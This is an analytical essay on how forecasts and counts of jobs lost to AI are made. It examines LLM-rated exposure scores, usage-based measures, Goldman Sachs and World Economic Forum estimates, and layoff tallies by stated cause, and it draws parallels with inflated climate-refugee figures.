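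The disagreements were widest for white-collar jobs. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 had rated economists 10% exposed, while GPT-5 put them at just over 50% and Claude at 80%. Claude also rated managers, from chief executives to factory supervisors, as highly exposed, and Gemini rated the same jobs very low. The 2023 rubric can be read to support either rating. Eloundou and colleagues had already noticed that raters had trouble scoring meetings, negotiations and counseling, where AI could help in theory but people would first have to change their habits, or where rules and norms call for a human.

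Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores to estimate how AI had affected employment. For individual workers, the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on the model. For counties, it changed from a statistically significant loss to a small gain that was not significant. The choice of model therefore changed whether a researcher would have reported an effect. It would be wrong to say that one model showed job losses and another showed job growth, because the small gain is compatible with no effect.

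A more specific rubric seems to make scores more consistent. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) assessed how feasible it would be to train an AI system on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a measure of success. Their raters first decided whether a task needs a body and, if it didn't, scored it on eight criteria, such as whether anyone can verify the result. Scores from three models, made by Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer of GLM, correlated at about 0.97 across occupations. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) also suggests that specificity matters, since it traced disagreements among eight models mainly to how they interpreted the rubric on the need for human or physical involvement.

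AI models can agree on a score and still be wrong. They learn from much of the same text, which now includes articles about which jobs AI threatens, so three models can share a mistake, just as several climate totals shared Myers's. Yin and colleagues call the approach circular because the technology being studied also does the measuring. They recommend reporting results from several models, which at least lets readers see how much the total depends on which model did the scoring.

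### Counting what people use AI for

One way to avoid this circularity is to look at what people do with AI. In March 2026 Anthropic, Claude's maker, published a measure it calls observed exposure. A task counts if the 2023 ratings classed it as feasible and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Anthropic gives a task full weight where Claude does it automatically and half weight where Claude assists a person, then averages across tasks, weighted by the time each takes. In computing and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were feasible in theory, but Claude covered 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%. Coverage was zero for 30% of US workers, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers.

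In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft took a similar approach, using 200,000 conversations that Americans had with the company's Copilot chatbot in 2024. They matched each conversation to general work activities, such as answering customers' questions, and counted an activity if it made up at least 0.05% of use. They scored each activity by how often Copilot completed the task and how much of the activity it could handle. Interpreters, writers and customer service representatives scored near the top. The scores correlated at 0.73 with the 2023 ratings, which is some reassurance about both. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses the Microsoft scores in its own AI exposure categories.

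Both measures are based on the content of conversations, and Microsoft's did not require the user to be at work. A retired person who asks Copilot for help with a letter therefore adds to the evidence that AI can do part of a secretary's job. Including such conversations is reasonable for finding out where AI is useful, but it doesn't show that secretaries use it.

A zero is harder to interpret than a high score. It may mean that AI can't do the task, that people use a different product for it, or that a law or an old software system prevents them from using AI for it. Anthropic gives the example of authorizing drug refills, which was rated fully exposed in 2023 but did not appear in Claude's records. Anthropic's measure also carries over the 2023 ratings' mistakes. As Mouchel and colleagues note, a task rated E0 in 2023 can never count as exposed, no matter how many people now use Claude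 for it.

The people in the records are not a cross-section of the workforce either, and collecting more conversations from the same users would not fix this. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical workers hold 3.4% of US jobs, but their kind of work accounts for 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer product and 52% in its business channel. Food preparation has 8.8% of the jobs and 0.7% of the conversations. When Yin and Ogut built exposure scores from each Claude channel separately and kept everything else the same, the estimated effects on employment had opposite signs. Adjusting the scores to match the workforce shrank the estimated effect by 93% for Claude and 42% for Copilot.

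Chat logs are also likely to miss the people a displacement forecast is about. A translator whose agency has replaced her stops sending work questions to a chatbot, so the records include translators who work with AI but not those who no longer work. Surveys can reach both groups. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of US workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in who uses AI. Anthropic (2026) explains that it began surveying its own users in April 2026 because its records had not shown AI's effects outside their sessions.

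### How the ranking changed after 2013

Every score reflects the state of AI when someone rated the job. The table compares Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities with later scores for the same occupations. The 2013 figures are probabilities that a whole occupation is automatable, while most of the later scores are shares of an occupation's tasks, so only the rankings are worth comparing.

| Occupation | 2013 | Later scores |
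|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 0.99 | 67% of tasks covered by Claude (2026) |
| Paralegals | 0.94 | 0.53 (2023), 0.86 (2026) |
| Fast-food cooks | 0.81 | Cooks had no coverage by Claude (2026) |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | No coverage by Claude; 0 out of 100 for trainability (2026) |
| Maids and housekeepers | 0.69 | 0 out of 100 for trainability (2026) |
| Market research analysts | 0.61 | 0.50 (2023), 0.89 (2026) |

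Dishwashers were scored as more at risk than market research analysts in 2013, but by 2026 the order had reversed. Data entry stayed near the top throughout. The research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) describes the same reversal across the economy, with older measures pointing to lower-paid workers in routine jobs and recent ones to analytical, administrative and managerial work. A retraining program based on the 2013 scores would have sent money to many of the wrong people.

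Part of the reversal comes from what the researchers chose to measure. Frey and Osborne asked about computer-controlled equipment, which includes robots. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink study only AI software, so they give a zero to every task that needs a body. Dishwashers therefore score zero, but that score is not a forecast of whether robots will take their jobs.

The rest comes from AI itself, so it matters when the ratings were made. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* found that older models rate the same tasks about 0.1 lower than newer ones and rank jobs somewhat differently. The 2023 ratings assumed a GPT-3.5-generation chatbot, yet economists were still using them in 2026. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) notes that people who use the scores don't always repeat the limits Eloundou and colleagues stated.

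But newer ratings are not necessarily better. GPT-5 rated jobs about twice as exposed as GPT-4 had, yet the Financial Times reports that GPT-4's ratings were the closest match to how people use AI. GPT-5's scores may turn out to match how people use AI in 2028, or they may be too high. The scores in Mouchel and colleagues' final index, which they adjusted to fit records of Claude's use, may be too low. The index lowered the score for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21, for children's doctors from 0.48 to 0.05, and for the average occupation from 0.35 to 0.25, although AI had improved enormously since 2023. It also rated 304 of the 1,288 tasks for which people are known to have used Claude as not exposed. Mouchel and colleagues answer that using AI for a task doesn't mean it halves the time. That is fair, but they relied on fairly small open models, and a stronger one might have rated some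 of those tasks differently.

The ranking of jobs by exposure could change again. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score low on existing measures because their work involves little text. But Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that AI could learn these jobs fairly easily, since a computer can simulate the setting and check the result.

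## Checking the step from exposed jobs to lost jobs

Even perfect exposure scores would not be enough to predict how many jobs AI will eliminate. Neil Thompson of MIT said on a Goldman Sachs podcast in mid-2026 that what AI can do is just the first of several things that must happen before jobs change. For example, an AI system might be able to check in patients at a doctor's office, but it can't give medical advice without access to private records. A system accurate enough to trust with the work may also cost more to run than it saves.

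A job that AI could do becomes a person out of work only if all of these are true:

- AI is technically able to do the work.
- Using AI costs less than paying the worker.
- The employer adopts it before the forecast's end date.
- The employer uses it to replace people, not to help them.
- Lower prices don't bring in enough new customers to save the job.
- The worker doesn't find another job.

Exposure scores measure only technical ability. A forecaster who wants the number of people out of work has to multiply by a share for each of the other conditions:

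people out of work = jobs × able × worth the cost × adopted × replacing × not offset by demand × no new job

Stopping before "no new job" gives the number of jobs displaced. Suppose a country has 100,000 bookkeepers, and take these invented shares:

| Condition | Share | Jobs remaining |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work | 50% | 50,000 |
| It costs less than the worker | 80% | 40,000 |
| Employers adopt it within ten years | 50% | 20,000 |
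| They use it to replace people | 50% | 10,000 |
| New demand doesn't save the job | 80% | 8,000 |
| The worker has no new job a year later | 25% | 2,000 |

In this example, AI displaces 8,000 jobs. A forecaster who leaves out adoption gets 16,000. One who also ignores the difference between replacing and assisting workers gets 32,000, and one who counts every exposed job as lost gets 50,000.

Multiplying shares magnifies small disagreements. Six shares of 90% leave 53% of the jobs, while six shares of 70% leave 12%, so two forecasters who disagree mildly about each condition can end up more than fourfold apart. The conditions also depend on one another, since employers adopt AI soonest where it is cheap and can replace someone. Each share should therefore describe only the jobs that have met the earlier conditions, or the product will usually be too low.

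New demand can also increase the number of jobs in an exposed occupation. Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers. Satellite navigation automated the most expert part of their work, knowing the routes, so many more people could do the job. Pay fell, but there are now far more drivers, including those who work for Uber. Proofreaders were exposed too, but spell-checkers took over the part of their work that almost anyone could do. There are now fewer proofreaders, and they earn more.

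A forecaster must also define a lost job. *Nobody knows how many jobs will "be automated"* (2023), from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, lists some of the things an "automated" job can mean. The worker may end up on welfare, move to a similar job elsewhere, or keep the same title and employer while a machine takes over some of their tasks.

### Evidence for the later conditions

Evidence on cost and adoption suggests that AI could do far more tasks than employers can profitably automate or have automated so far. Thompson's research group found that automating a task would often not pay, because the system would have to be so exacting. Thompson also recalls that people in the 1980s identified many routine tasks that computers could take over, and that employers have automated only a fraction of them. *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (Goldman Sachs, 2025) cites a survey in which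 9.3% of US companies had used generative AI in production during the previous two weeks.

Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025) reports that Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs saw a "clear skew" towards companies using AI to raise productivity and revenue rather than to cut costs. It also describes a survey of 100 of the bank's investment bankers about how their clients use AI. The bankers' answers are secondhand evidence, and a company that uses AI to grow may still hire fewer people than it would have without AI.

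New demand already offsets some of the losses. When AI helps workers, it can lower the cost of what they produce, which can raise sales and employment. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) subtracts these gains from the losses and estimates that AI reduced US job growth by about 16,000 a month over the past year. By June the bank's estimate was about 11,000, according to *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026). AI also creates work outside the jobs it affects. Goldman puts employment from building data centers at 319,000 jobs above trend, more than the number of layoffs that companies have blamed on AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

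There is better evidence on the chance of finding a new job. Goldman's Pierfrancesco Mei used a government survey of people who had lost a job involuntarily. Those who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer than others to find work, and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Among workers who lost a job they had held for at least three years, whatever the cause, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 were working again by January 2026, but only 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64. The 25% in the bookkeeper table would be about right for the younger group and much too low for the older one. The survey includes only people who lost a job, so it misses graduates who were never hired.

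### Goldman's 300 million

The figure of 300 million full-time equivalents covers only work that AI is technically able to do. Hatzius and colleagues judged that AI could automate 13 of the 39 general work activities in O*NET, such as processing information and scheduling. They counted tasks only up to level 4 on O*NET's seven-point difficulty scale. That includes working out the interest cost of financing a new building, which is level 4, but excludes analyzing the cost of medical care at every US hospital, which is level 6. They then averaged the tasks in each occupation, treated jobs that are largely physical or outdoors as impossible to automate, and weighted the results by employment. They estimated that AI could automate 25% of US work, ranging from 46% in office support to 1% in cleaning buildings and grounds.

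For the rest of the world they adjusted for each country's mix of industries and assumed that AI would not affect farming in emerging economies, which brought the share down to 18%. If 300 million jobs are 18% of the total, the total is about 1.7 billion. The world has roughly twice that many workers, so the calculation presumably leaves out some countries or kinds of work.

The same paper has a much smaller figure for jobs that AI might replace. Hatzius and colleagues assumed, "for illustration", that AI would probably replace workers in jobs with at least 50% of their tasks exposed, and would assist those in jobs with 10% to 49%. That gave 7% of US jobs replaced, 63% assisted and 30% unaffected. The 50% cutoff stands in for cost, adoption and the employer's choice between replacing and assisting workers. An occupation at 51% counts as replaced and one at 49% as assisted, though an employer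 would see little difference between them.

### From 6-7% to 9%

For Goldman's newer estimates, Briggs and Sarah Dong forecast how much AI will raise productivity, then multiply by the job losses that accompanied similar gains in the past, without working through each condition in the chain. In their January 2026 note, which Edwards (2026) covered in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, they forecast a 15% productivity gain and used the historical relationship to estimate 6-7% displacement and a 0.6-point rise in unemployment.

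In June 2026, Briggs raised the displacement figure to about 9%, or 15 million US workers over ten years. The productivity forecast was still 15%, so Goldman had not become more pessimistic about the technology. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* explains that the old method measured the number of unemployed people, while the new one measures the flow of workers out of existing jobs. That flow includes people who quickly find other work, so a higher number makes sense.

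The new method relies on one historical ratio. Each 1% of productivity gained from technology raised the rate of job destruction by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points over the next two years. Multiplying the 15% productivity gain by 0.6 gives the 9%. Using 0.5 instead would give 7.5%, or about 12.5 million workers, which is 2.5 million fewer.

If 15 million is 9% of US workers, the US has about 167 million workers, so all of Goldman's US figures can be put on the same scale.

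| Measure | Share | Millions of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours that AI could automate | 25% | 42 (full-time equivalents) |
| Hours saved if output stayed the same | 13% | 22 (full-time equivalents) |
| Workers displaced, June 2026 method | 9% | 15 |
| Workers displaced, January 2026 method | 6-7% | 10-12 |
| Extra unemployed at the peak, January 2026 | 0.6 points | 1 |

The 13% is calculated from the 15% and is not Goldman's own figure. Workers who are 15% more productive need 13% fewer hours to produce the same amount. A headline writer could draw any figure in the last column from the same bank's research, even though the largest is about 40 times the smallest.

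If 15 million people lose their jobs over ten years, that is 1.5 million a year. If each is out of work for a year, about 1.5 million are unemployed at any moment, or 0.9% of workers, which fits Briggs's expectation that unemployment will rise by less than one percentage point. Briggs also argues that a 5% increase in the pace of job creation would absorb them all. The US creates about 30 million jobs a year, so a 5% increase would add 1.5 million a year.

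But the new jobs may not suit the people who need them. Evan Tylenda, also of Goldman Sachs, said in *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) that the economy will most need fast-food workers, cleaners and home health aides, along with electricians and other skilled technical workers. Few displaced accountants will want the low-paid jobs, and the skilled ones take years of training.

Goldman's displacement figure also leaves out jobs that employers never fill. In October 2026 Briggs estimated that slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3%, or about 5 million jobs, on top of the 9% displaced, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The headline's "one in 11" covers only the 9%.

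The 2023 and January 2026 estimates of displacement, 7% and 6-7%, probably don't independently confirm each other. In 2023, Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI would displace 7% of workers when they calculated that it would add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth for ten years, or about 15% in total. Briggs and Dong later used 15% to estimate displacement. If they took that figure from the 2023 work, which the match suggests but doesn't prove, their estimate partly depends on the earlier 7% assumption. Removing that assumption would lower the 15% by only about a fifth, because the 2023 model still produced 1.2 points a year with no displacement.

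Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist on the same podcast as Thompson, expected net job losses of less than 2-4% within five years. Goldman's 9% is not directly comparable because it is a gross figure and covers ten years. Acemoglu and Briggs disagree more about the long run than about the next few years. Acemoglu expected larger net losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers, whereas Briggs expected new jobs to eventually absorb the displaced workers.

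### The World Economic Forum's 92 million

Another way to get from exposed jobs to lost jobs is to ask employers what they expect. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, did this in late 2024 for its *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), which draws on more than 1,000 employers who together employ 14.1 million workers in 55 economies. The Forum combined their expectations for each kind of job with employment data from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. If employers expected to cut cashiers by 10%, and there were 5 million cashiers, the total of lost jobs would rise by about 500,000.

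The World Economic Forum's *Jobs outlook* (2025) projected that 92 million jobs would be displaced and 170 million created by 2030. Both figures also reflect employers' expectations about the green transition, aging populations, trade conflict and an uncertain economy, so neither is a forecast about AI alone.

Employers know their own plans, including whether they intend to replace people, so the survey covers several conditions that exposure scores ignore. But the 170 million is 14% of the jobs the Forum counts, which implies a base of about 1.2 billion formal jobs. The surveyed companies employ just over 1% of that number and average about 14,000 workers each, so the survey largely misses small businesses. It also can't include companies that don't exist yet. The total excludes informal workers, such as street vendors. Adding up employers' plans can also count the same growth twice, for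 example when two supermarket chains each plan to hire because they expect to take the other's customers.

Subtracting the 92 million jobs projected to be lost from the 170 million projected to be created gives a net gain of 78 million, but a cashier who loses her job in Manila can't necessarily become a nurse in Munich. People planning retraining need the number of lost jobs broken down by country and occupation.

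A net figure can easily change sign between forecasts. The Forum previously forecast that employers would create 69 million jobs and displace 83 million by 2027, a net loss of 14 million (Allwork.Space, 2024). In the next edition, forecast displacement rose only to 92 million while forecast job creation more than doubled, which turned the net loss into a net gain.

Part of that growth comes from counting more jobs. The 83 million and 69 million together made up 23% of the jobs counted, which implies a base of about 660 million, little more than half the later one. Displacement fell from about 13% to 8% of the base even though the number of displaced jobs rose.

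No newer edition has replaced these figures. The World Economic Forum's *Our insights and tools* still directs readers to the 2025 data. The Forum's later paper, *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, presents different scenarios for how AI and the supply of skills could develop by 2030.

### People who stay and people who cannot leave

Myers skipped the same step when he counted all 162 million people at risk from the sea as refugees. The political scientists Frank Biermann and Ingrid Boas showed how much protection alone can reduce the number of people affected by storm surges. In their figures, protection lowers the number from 82 million to 14 million in Africa and from 141 million to 76 million in Asia.

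Once protection is taken into account, 17% of the original number remains in Africa and 54% in Asia, so a single worldwide share would be wrong for both. The 90 million people still counted are affected, not displaced.

Observed cases suggest that only a minority of the people exposed leave. The UK Government Office for Science's *Migration and Global Environmental Change* (2011), also known as the Foresight report, cites a survey on the island of Hatia in Bangladesh, where 22% of households used migration to cities to cope after tidal surges and 16% did so after riverbank erosion. Around 100,000 people, one in 16 of the population, left Karakalpakstan in Central Asia, partly because the drying of the Aral Sea had ruined their livelihoods. Five years after Hurricane Katrina, the population of the New Orleans region was 25.4% lower. These cases differ too much to average.

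Some people stay because a drought or flood has destroyed the savings, crops or land that would have paid for the move. In Kenya, households with poor soil sent members away to earn money, but in Uganda, where migrating was expensive, deteriorating soil made people less likely to leave. The Foresight report concludes that environmental change is as likely to prevent migration as to cause it, and that millions of people will be unable to leave very dangerous places.

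A forecast that correctly leaves these people out of the displacement total can still mislead, because they may be worse off than those who moved. Similarly, an AI forecast could miss workers who stay in an exposed job on worse terms because they can't afford to retrain. The taxi drivers whose pay fell after satellite navigation kept their jobs, so a count of displaced workers would not include them.

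The Foresight report also rejects estimates that assume all or some proportion of the people in a danger zone will migrate, because a fixed percentage can't capture how people respond to danger. Some even move towards it. The report projects that between 114 million and 192 million more people could live on urban floodplains in Africa and Asia by 2060 than in 2000, mostly for reasons unrelated to the environment. The same objection applies to the bookkeeper table. Its shares help identify what a total leaves out, but a forecaster who treats them as constants will miss new bookkeepers entering the occupation or employers changing their minds.

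### If AI spreads faster or further than earlier technologies

Goldman's 9% depends on AI displacing workers at about the rate that earlier technologies did. Many people who work on AI think it will be faster and more general, and they could be right. Hatzius and colleagues noted that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days and that its plain-language interface could speed adoption. But they also noted that the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer began about 20 years after each invention, when roughly half of US businesses had adopted it. Thompson adds that spreadsheets are narrow but reliable, while AI can attempt almost anything but sometimes gets it wrong, so it needs more supervision.

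Faster adoption mainly changes how many people are out of work at once. According to Faster, Please!'s *Don’t Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), Goldman's January note estimated that unemployment would peak about 1.2 percentage points higher, instead of 0.6, if adoption is faster than expected or if AI displaces more labor than past technologies. If both happen, the rise would be around 2.4 points, or 4 million people.

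A recession could have a similar effect. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs has held steady during economic growth and fallen sharply in downturns. Across 25 occupations that past technology disrupted, employment fell an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. A ten-year forecast that spreads losses evenly could therefore get the total right but greatly underestimate losses in the worst year.

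More capable AI changes the total. When Hatzius and colleagues raised the difficulty limit in their model from level 4 to level 6, the share of US work exposed to AI rose only from 25% to 27%, but the annual productivity boost nearly doubled, from 1.5 to 2.9 points. Over ten years that would be about 29%, which Briggs's ratio of 0.6 would convert to 17% of workers, or 29 million people. The level 4 limit was set in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, and looks low now. Adding robots raised the exposed share to 35%. Acemoglu calls the combination of AI and robotics the biggest wildcard, because physical tasks make up about half of US work.

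Goldman's confidence that workers will find new jobs is also conditional. Its economists doubt that higher unemployment would be permanent "as long as human labor maintains a competitive advantage" in some parts of production. If machines could do nearly everything better and more cheaply, the historical record would be a poor guide, because no earlier technology came close to that. Data on past technologies can't settle this serious objection.

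Someone who expects AI to affect jobs differently from past technologies can still use the chain by changing the shares and giving reasons. For the 100,000 bookkeepers, raising adoption from 50% to 90% and replacement from 50% to 80% increases displaced jobs from 8,000 to about 23,000. If AI can also do 90% of the work instead of 50%, the number rises to about 41,000.

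## Checking losses that are counted by stated cause

Goldman's 15 million and Myers's 200 million are forecasts, whereas stated-cause counts cover losses that have already happened or been announced. These counts seem more reliable because the people or jobs in them can usually be traced to a real event. But whoever compiles them must decide who names the cause, whether an event can have more than one cause, and whether to count planned losses before anyone has left.

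Suppose an insurer loses a large contract, buys software that reads claims, and announces that it will close an office of 80 people. Over the next year 50 of them leave and the company finds other work for 30. The number of jobs counted as lost to AI depends on which cause the counter accepts and whether the count includes the 30 who stayed. It is zero if the counter accepts a company press release that blames the contract, and 80 if the counter accepts a claim by the staff union that the software was to blame. Counting only the people who left reduces the 80 to 50, and splitting those 50 evenly between the contract and the software gives 25.

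### Disaster victims renamed as climate refugees

In 2013 Chris Bryant, then the British Labour Party's immigration spokesman, said the UN estimated that climate change had displaced 20 million people in 2008, compared with 4.6 million displaced by conflict or violence. BBC Radio 4's *More or Less* (2013), which checks statistics in the news, asked Alex Randall about the claim. Randall worked for a charity that raises awareness of climate refugees, so he had reason to welcome a large number, but he said the 20 million came from adding up people displaced by natural disasters and calling them climate refugees. He said climate change might have made some of those disasters more likely, but nobody could attribute every displacement to it alone.

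The 20 million people counted were really displaced by disasters, but Bryant's wording changed the cause to climate change. This in effect assumed that none of these disasters would have happened in 2008 without it. If climate change had instead made each disaster 25% more likely, it would account for a fifth of the displacement (0.25 ÷ 1.25), or 4 million people, which is fewer than the 4.6 million displaced by conflict. The 25% is invented, and the real effect certainly varied between disasters, but even a fairly large effect could reverse Bryant's comparison.

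The comparison was also uneven because, as Randall pointed out, people who flee a disaster tend to go a short distance, stay briefly and return. In a yearly total, a family that sheltered in a school for four nights counts as much as one that a war kept away for ten years.

Arthur Westing, an ecologist who studied the environmental effects of war, had assigned the cause differently in 1992. He took the number of displaced people worldwide, 41.5 million, subtracted an earlier total of 26.4 million, and treated the difference of 15.1 million as environmental refugees. Bryant's count at least began with people whom a disaster had driven out. Westing attributed the whole increase to the environment, although new wars or agencies getting better at finding displaced people could also have caused it.

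The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre, a research group in Geneva, is more careful about causes. It compiles the disaster figures behind the average of 21.9 million displacements a year that Beyer and Milan reported. Its analysts estimate how many people a single event, such as a cyclone, drove from home, using evacuation figures, head counts in shelters and the number of houses destroyed. If a cyclone destroys 2,000 houses in a district where five people usually share a house, they can estimate that it displaced about 10,000 people. They label the total by type of disaster and don't try to estimate how much of it climate change caused.

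Randall, who also wrote the Climate and Migration Coalition's page on the subject, suggests a sentence that keeps to that label. It gives the number of people "displaced by weather related disasters this year" and adds separately that climate change is likely to make such figures worse. He admits that it is less catchy than a total of climate refugees.

An event-based count still misses people who leave gradually. In Randall's example, typhoons flood a farmer's land in Bangladesh with salt water more and more often. After several years the farm earns too little, so the farmer moves to a nearby town and finds another job. No single storm drove this person out, so a count of storm displacement would probably miss the move. As a measure of climate displacement, the Centre's total is therefore too high because it includes people displaced by storms that would have happened anyway, and too low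 because it omits people like the farmer, and nobody knows which error is bigger.

### The Challenger count of announced job cuts

The most quoted count of US job losses blamed on AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that companies hire to help laid-off staff find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employers gave. Employers cited AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). They cited it for 87,714 in the first five months of 2026.

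The firm's newest report came out on 3 December 2026. Blumenfeld (2026), *Challenger Report*, gives the totals for all reasons. Giella (2026), *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, gives the AI figures for January to November. Lichtenberg's December article on Goldman's layoff count gives the AI figures for May and October, and a summary on the Chinese finance site 中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), gives the one for November alone.

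| Period | Cuts citing AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

May and November together supplied 42% of the year's AI total. The monthly figure in October was about a thirtieth of May's. AI's ability to do office work didn't fall that much, so the monthly figures mostly follow the timing of a few large announcements. A headline that multiplies one month by twelve could give anywhere from about 15,000 a year, using October, to about 460,000, using May.

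AI's share of announced job cuts more than quadrupled in a year, partly because employers announced 41% fewer cuts overall. The total fell largely because the federal government had made so many cuts in 2025. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI would have been 12% of it.

The firm's list of reasons also mixes actions, such as closing a department, with causes, such as a weak market. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), covering the year to November 2025, attributes 178,531 cuts to closing a store, unit or department, 128,255 to restructuring, 245,086 to market and economic conditions, and 293,753 to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. If a company shuts its billing department because software now sends the bills, the cuts could belong under closing, restructuring or AI. The firm appears to put each cut under a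 single reason, so the AI figure depends on which description the employer stressed.

AI first appeared among the stated reasons for job losses in 2023. Some of the growth since then in losses attributed to AI may come from employers learning to use the label. The term "environmental refugee" also appeared more often after 1985, but that increase didn't show how many more people had moved.

Even the firm treats employers' stated reasons as causes in one paragraph of the 2025 report. It writes that employers "cited" AI for 6,280 cuts in November, and in the next sentence that AI "is responsible for" 54,694. Bryant made the same change when he relabeled people displaced by disasters as people displaced by climate change.

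Westing's subtraction would give badly wrong results here. Announced cuts rose by 448,255 between the first eleven months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. Attributing the whole rise to AI would produce a total eight times what employers reported for AI, but DOGE alone explains most of the rise. A year later announced cuts fell by 478,311, so the same method would imply that AI had saved nearly half a million jobs.

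### Plans counted before anyone leaves

The Challenger figures count announced cuts, and some of the jobs will not go for years. Blumenfeld mentions that Procter & Gamble, the consumer-products company, announced in November that it wants 20% to 30% fewer people working in product supply by 2030. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and insurers announced a record 5,711. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told reporters that these were the industries now citing AI. Together they announced 22,518 cuts for all reasons, slightly more than the month's AI total of 20,992, so they probably accounted for most of the AI cuts.

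If so, much of November's figure consists of jobs that companies plan to cut over about four years, so it isn't comparable to a month of actual dismissals in government data. A company can also reach its target by not replacing people who retire, so an announced "cut" may never involve a layoff.

In a second count, reported by Lichtenberg, Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs found 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. They included a cut only if a company announced layoffs and named AI as the reason. Challenger's total from 2023 to the end of October 2026 was about 193,000, and the two figures for October alone were almost the same. This agreement shows that both counts record employers' announcements fairly accurately, but not whether the employers were right about the cause, since both counts depend on what the employers said.

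Goldman's estimate that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month also can't confirm Challenger's figures, because it is a net figure from a model and Challenger's is a gross total of planned cuts. The AI-cited cuts of 2026 average about 12,900 a month, but the two figures are close only by coincidence.

### New York's checkbox

New York State asks employers a similar question on an official form and gets a completely different answer. State law requires employers to warn workers and the state Department of Labor before a large layoff, through a notice named after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. In March 2025 the department added a checkbox to the notice asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer who ticks it must name the technology. The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports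 that a little over a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box. They gave reasons such as the economy, a lost contract, bankruptcy, a sale or a relocation.

Between January 2025 and April 2026, a slightly longer period, employers across the country cited AI for about 104,000 announced job cuts. If one in twenty of those jobs had been in New York, which is only a guess, the state should have received notice of about 5,000, so a count of zero is hard to explain by chance.

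The state's figure has not visibly changed since. Giella still cited the first-year zero on 3 December 2026. Individual notices have continued to arrive, and their stated reasons can be uninformative. On 30 November the department posted one from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges covering 731 workers at a Manhattan office, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges layoffs in New York* (2026). The reason given was "Other", which leaves unclear whether the closure was an office move, a cut or something else.

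Part of the gap comes from which layoffs require a notice. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explain in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* that, apart from closures and some other cases, the rule covers layoffs of at least 25 full-time employees who make up at least a third of the site's staff, or of at least 250 employees regardless of share. An office of 600 people that lays off 100 of them meets neither threshold. AI seems more likely to eliminate some of a large office's jobs than all of them, so the form probably misses many of the layoffs where AI matters most.

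The question is also unclear. Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory, but The National Law Review notes that the state never changed the law to match the form, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure whether their software counts as "automation", or whether AI has to be the only reason for the layoffs. If employers' lawyers disagree about the checkbox, some employers will probably leave it blank to be safe.

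### Why employers give different answers

Layoff announcements and state forms have different readers. Investors and executives are generally optimistic that AI will raise profits, as Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) observed when New York first proposed the disclosure. A chief executive who blames AI for 1,000 cuts tells shareholders that the company is modern and its costs will fall, while blaming weak sales would tell them that the business is in trouble.

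An employer gets no such reward for ticking the box on a state form, and doing so creates a record that a regulator, a union or a laid-off worker could use later. New York legislators have proposed a bill that would require employers who displace workers with automation to give them 90 days of continued work, equivalent pay or retraining. Willful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day. The bill was not law when The National Law Review described it in May 2026, but an employer who expects a law like it has a reason not to cite automation on a government form.

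Employers can also honestly give different answers in the two places. Suppose a software company ends some projects, dismisses the 100 people working on them, and spends the savings on computing power for a new AI product. It can truthfully tell investors that it made the cuts because of AI, and truthfully leave New York's box blank, because automation didn't replace anyone. Andy Challenger described this kind of case in April 2026, when he said that the money for the jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. There could be many such cases, since companies worldwide are spending over $1 trillion on AI in 2026, by Goldman's count.

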